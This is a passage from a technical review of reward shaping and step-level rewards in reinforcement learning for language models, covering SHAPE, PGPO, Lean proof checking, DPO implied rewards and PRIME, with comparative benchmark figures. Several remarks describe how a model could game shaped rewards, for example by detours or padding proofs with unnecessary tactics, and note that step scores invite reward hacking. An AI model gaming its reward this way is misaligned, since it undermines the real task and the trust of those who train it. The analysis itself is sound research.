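For three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, SHAPE raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points over GRPO and used 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens.

They also criticise an earlier method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning, which bases each segment's bonus on the final reward minus the potential at the start of the segment. They argue that a model could profit by worsening its position and then recovering. This would be true if a segment also got credit for later bonuses. But if it gets only its own bonus, the potential at its start is just a baseline, and the model gains nothing on average from the detour. Late in training with this method, they observed sudden increases in how often the potential fell from one segment to the next. Deliberate detours could explain this, but so could other kinds of instability.

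### Agents that meet the same observation again

*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses changes in potential to train agents that act over many turns in ALFWorld, a text-based household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. If an attempt fails, all its actions have a return of zero, apart from small penalties for invalid ones, so the return doesn't distinguish useful actions from useless ones. Across attempts, PGPO groups all steps with exactly the same current observation and uses their average return as the potential. Opening a cabinet can then get more credit than walking to the same cabinet again, even if both attempts fail, because other attempts did better after opening it.

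The grouping makes states recur only because it ignores the history. Arriving at a closed cabinet can look the same whether or not the agent is carrying the heated mug that belongs inside, so the two situations share one potential.

PGPO normalises the changes in potential within each group and adds them to the advantage. By default, it leaves the discount factor out of these changes, although its returns may use one. Zheng and colleagues state that the resulting training signal lacks the policy invariance of the original theorem. The normalisation does less harm here than in the example above, because training never adds up the normalised changes. Subtracting the group's average serves as a baseline, and dividing by the group's spread changes the size of an update but not which action the potential favours.

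With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PGPO succeeded in 75.0 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with 71.5 percent for HGPO, the best earlier method in the comparison, and 56.8 percent for GRPO. In unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, PGPO's success rate was 88.7 percent, slightly below HGPO's 90.2 percent.

On familiar household tasks, step-level credit without the potential gave 89.7 percent success. Success fell to 87.6 percent when Zheng and colleagues added the potential at full strength, and rose to 93.0 percent when they reduced its weight on tasks the model already solved often. They evaluated each trained model with three random seeds, so the results do not measure variation between separate training runs.

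### A proof checker as judge

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) replaces the learned process reward model with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. If the proof succeeds, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1.

Lean's checks are far more reliable than a learned score, but they measure correctness rather than progress. In one failed proof, the model applied a series of valid tactics that could not lead to the result, and only the last tactic received the larger penalty.

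In an appendix, Kim and Yun write the scores as changes in a potential that is zero at the end of the proof, but they do not claim a formal guarantee. Their construction works backwards from one finished proof, so the potential at each step depends on text that the model has not yet written. A successful proof of three tactics has a total score of 3, which requires a potential of −3 for the theorem's statement. A failed proof with two valid tactics and one error has a total of −0.2, which requires a potential of 0.2 for the same statement, and no function of the state alone can have both values.

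If training added up these scores, a successful proof would gain 1 from every unnecessary tactic. Kim and Yun credited each tactic with only its own score, minus the group's average success rate, and proof lengths stayed stable. They also tried crediting each tactic with the sum of its own score and all later ones. The model trained this way solved 57.5 percent of MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, within 64 attempts, compared with 59.2 percent for their main method.

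### Rewards from a model's own probabilities

Step rewards can also come from a language model's own probabilities. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues give the reward it implies for each step or token as

β log [π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far)]

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the original model and β is a constant.

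If π is the best policy for some reward on finished responses, minus a penalty of β for each unit of divergence from π_ref, then the formula for agents with a bonus for unpredictability carries over, with π_ref as the reference. The implied reward of a token is its task reward plus V*(s′) − V*(s), where V* accounts for the penalty and is zero at the end of the response. The implied reward is therefore the reward on finished responses, shaped with V* as the potential.

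For example, let β = 1 and suppose the original model is equally likely to begin with A or B. After A it finds the right answer, which has a reward of 1, half the time, and after B it never does. The value after A is ln(0.5e + 0.5) ≈ 0.62, the value after B is 0, and the value of the prompt is ln(0.5 × 1.86 + 0.5) ≈ 0.36. Writing A has an implied reward of 0.26, and finishing correctly adds 0.38. A right response totals 0.64 and every wrong one totals −0.36, a difference of exactly 1.

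Any trained model is the best policy for some reward of this kind, but not necessarily for the one its designers intended. The token rewards add up to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the whole response's probability after training to its probability before. This total varies between responses, so adding the token rewards to a reward for correct answers introduces a second objective. This is safe if the second objective agrees with the answer checker, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

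PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses such rewards. They need no step labels, because a model that scores responses by likelihood ratios also learns to score steps when it is trained only on which responses are right. Cheng and colleagues note that such methods still rely heavily on checked answers. In their comparison, a published PRIME model averaged 48.9 percent, and their own model trained only on right answers averaged 48.3 percent. The models also differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the token rewards.

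*Dense Reward for Free*, by Chan and colleagues (2024), divides an existing reward among the tokens of a response. According to Kim and Yun, it gives important tokens larger shares based on a language model's attention, which measures how strongly the model draws on each token. If the shares add up to the original reward, the extra rewards sum to zero for every response, which satisfies the condition on endings.

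Dividing a response's reward among its tokens can still distort training if the shares come from attention over the finished response, because later tokens then affect the shares of earlier ones. Suppose two possible final tokens lead to equally good responses, but one receives 90 percent of the attention and the other 30 percent. The two responses earn the same total reward, but a method that credits each token only with the rewards from that point on would favour the first token.

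### Step rewards compared with outcome rewards

Four of the studies tested whether step-level signals improve on an outcome reward alone. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Study | Model and test | Outcome reward only | With step-level signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of five benchmarks | 48.3 | 53.3 |
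| Ai and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, average of five benchmarks | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| Kim and Yun | STP-Lean, MiniF2F, 64 attempts | 57.9 | 59.2 |

The largest gain is uncertain because most of it comes from one small benchmark. AMC23, one of the five benchmarks Cheng and colleagues used, has only 40 problems. The model trained with both rewards solved 33 of them and the model trained with only outcome rewards solved 24, a difference that accounts for 4.5 of the 5 percentage points gained in the average. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved version of each model, which favours methods whose results fluctuate. The gain in speed may matter more, since training with step scores took about 30 percent as many training steps as training with outcome rewards to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

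The benefit of tactic scores also depends on the test. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, Kim and Yun's model solved 19.0 percent within 64 attempts with or without tactic scores. Its result on MiniF2F was 56.8 percent with tactic scores alone, compared with 57.9 percent with outcome rewards alone.

Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome models for choosing among finished or partial solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Outcome rewards sometimes do better, and step scores are more open to reward hacking. The paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lists process reward models among the team's unsuccessful attempts.

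Assigning credit to individual actions can help even without a separate source of step rewards. GiGPO, which PGPO builds on, uses only final outcomes but compares actions taken after the same observation. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO succeeded in 90.2 percent of familiar household tasks, compared with 72.8 percent for GRPO. PGPO's changes in potential added about three more percentage points.
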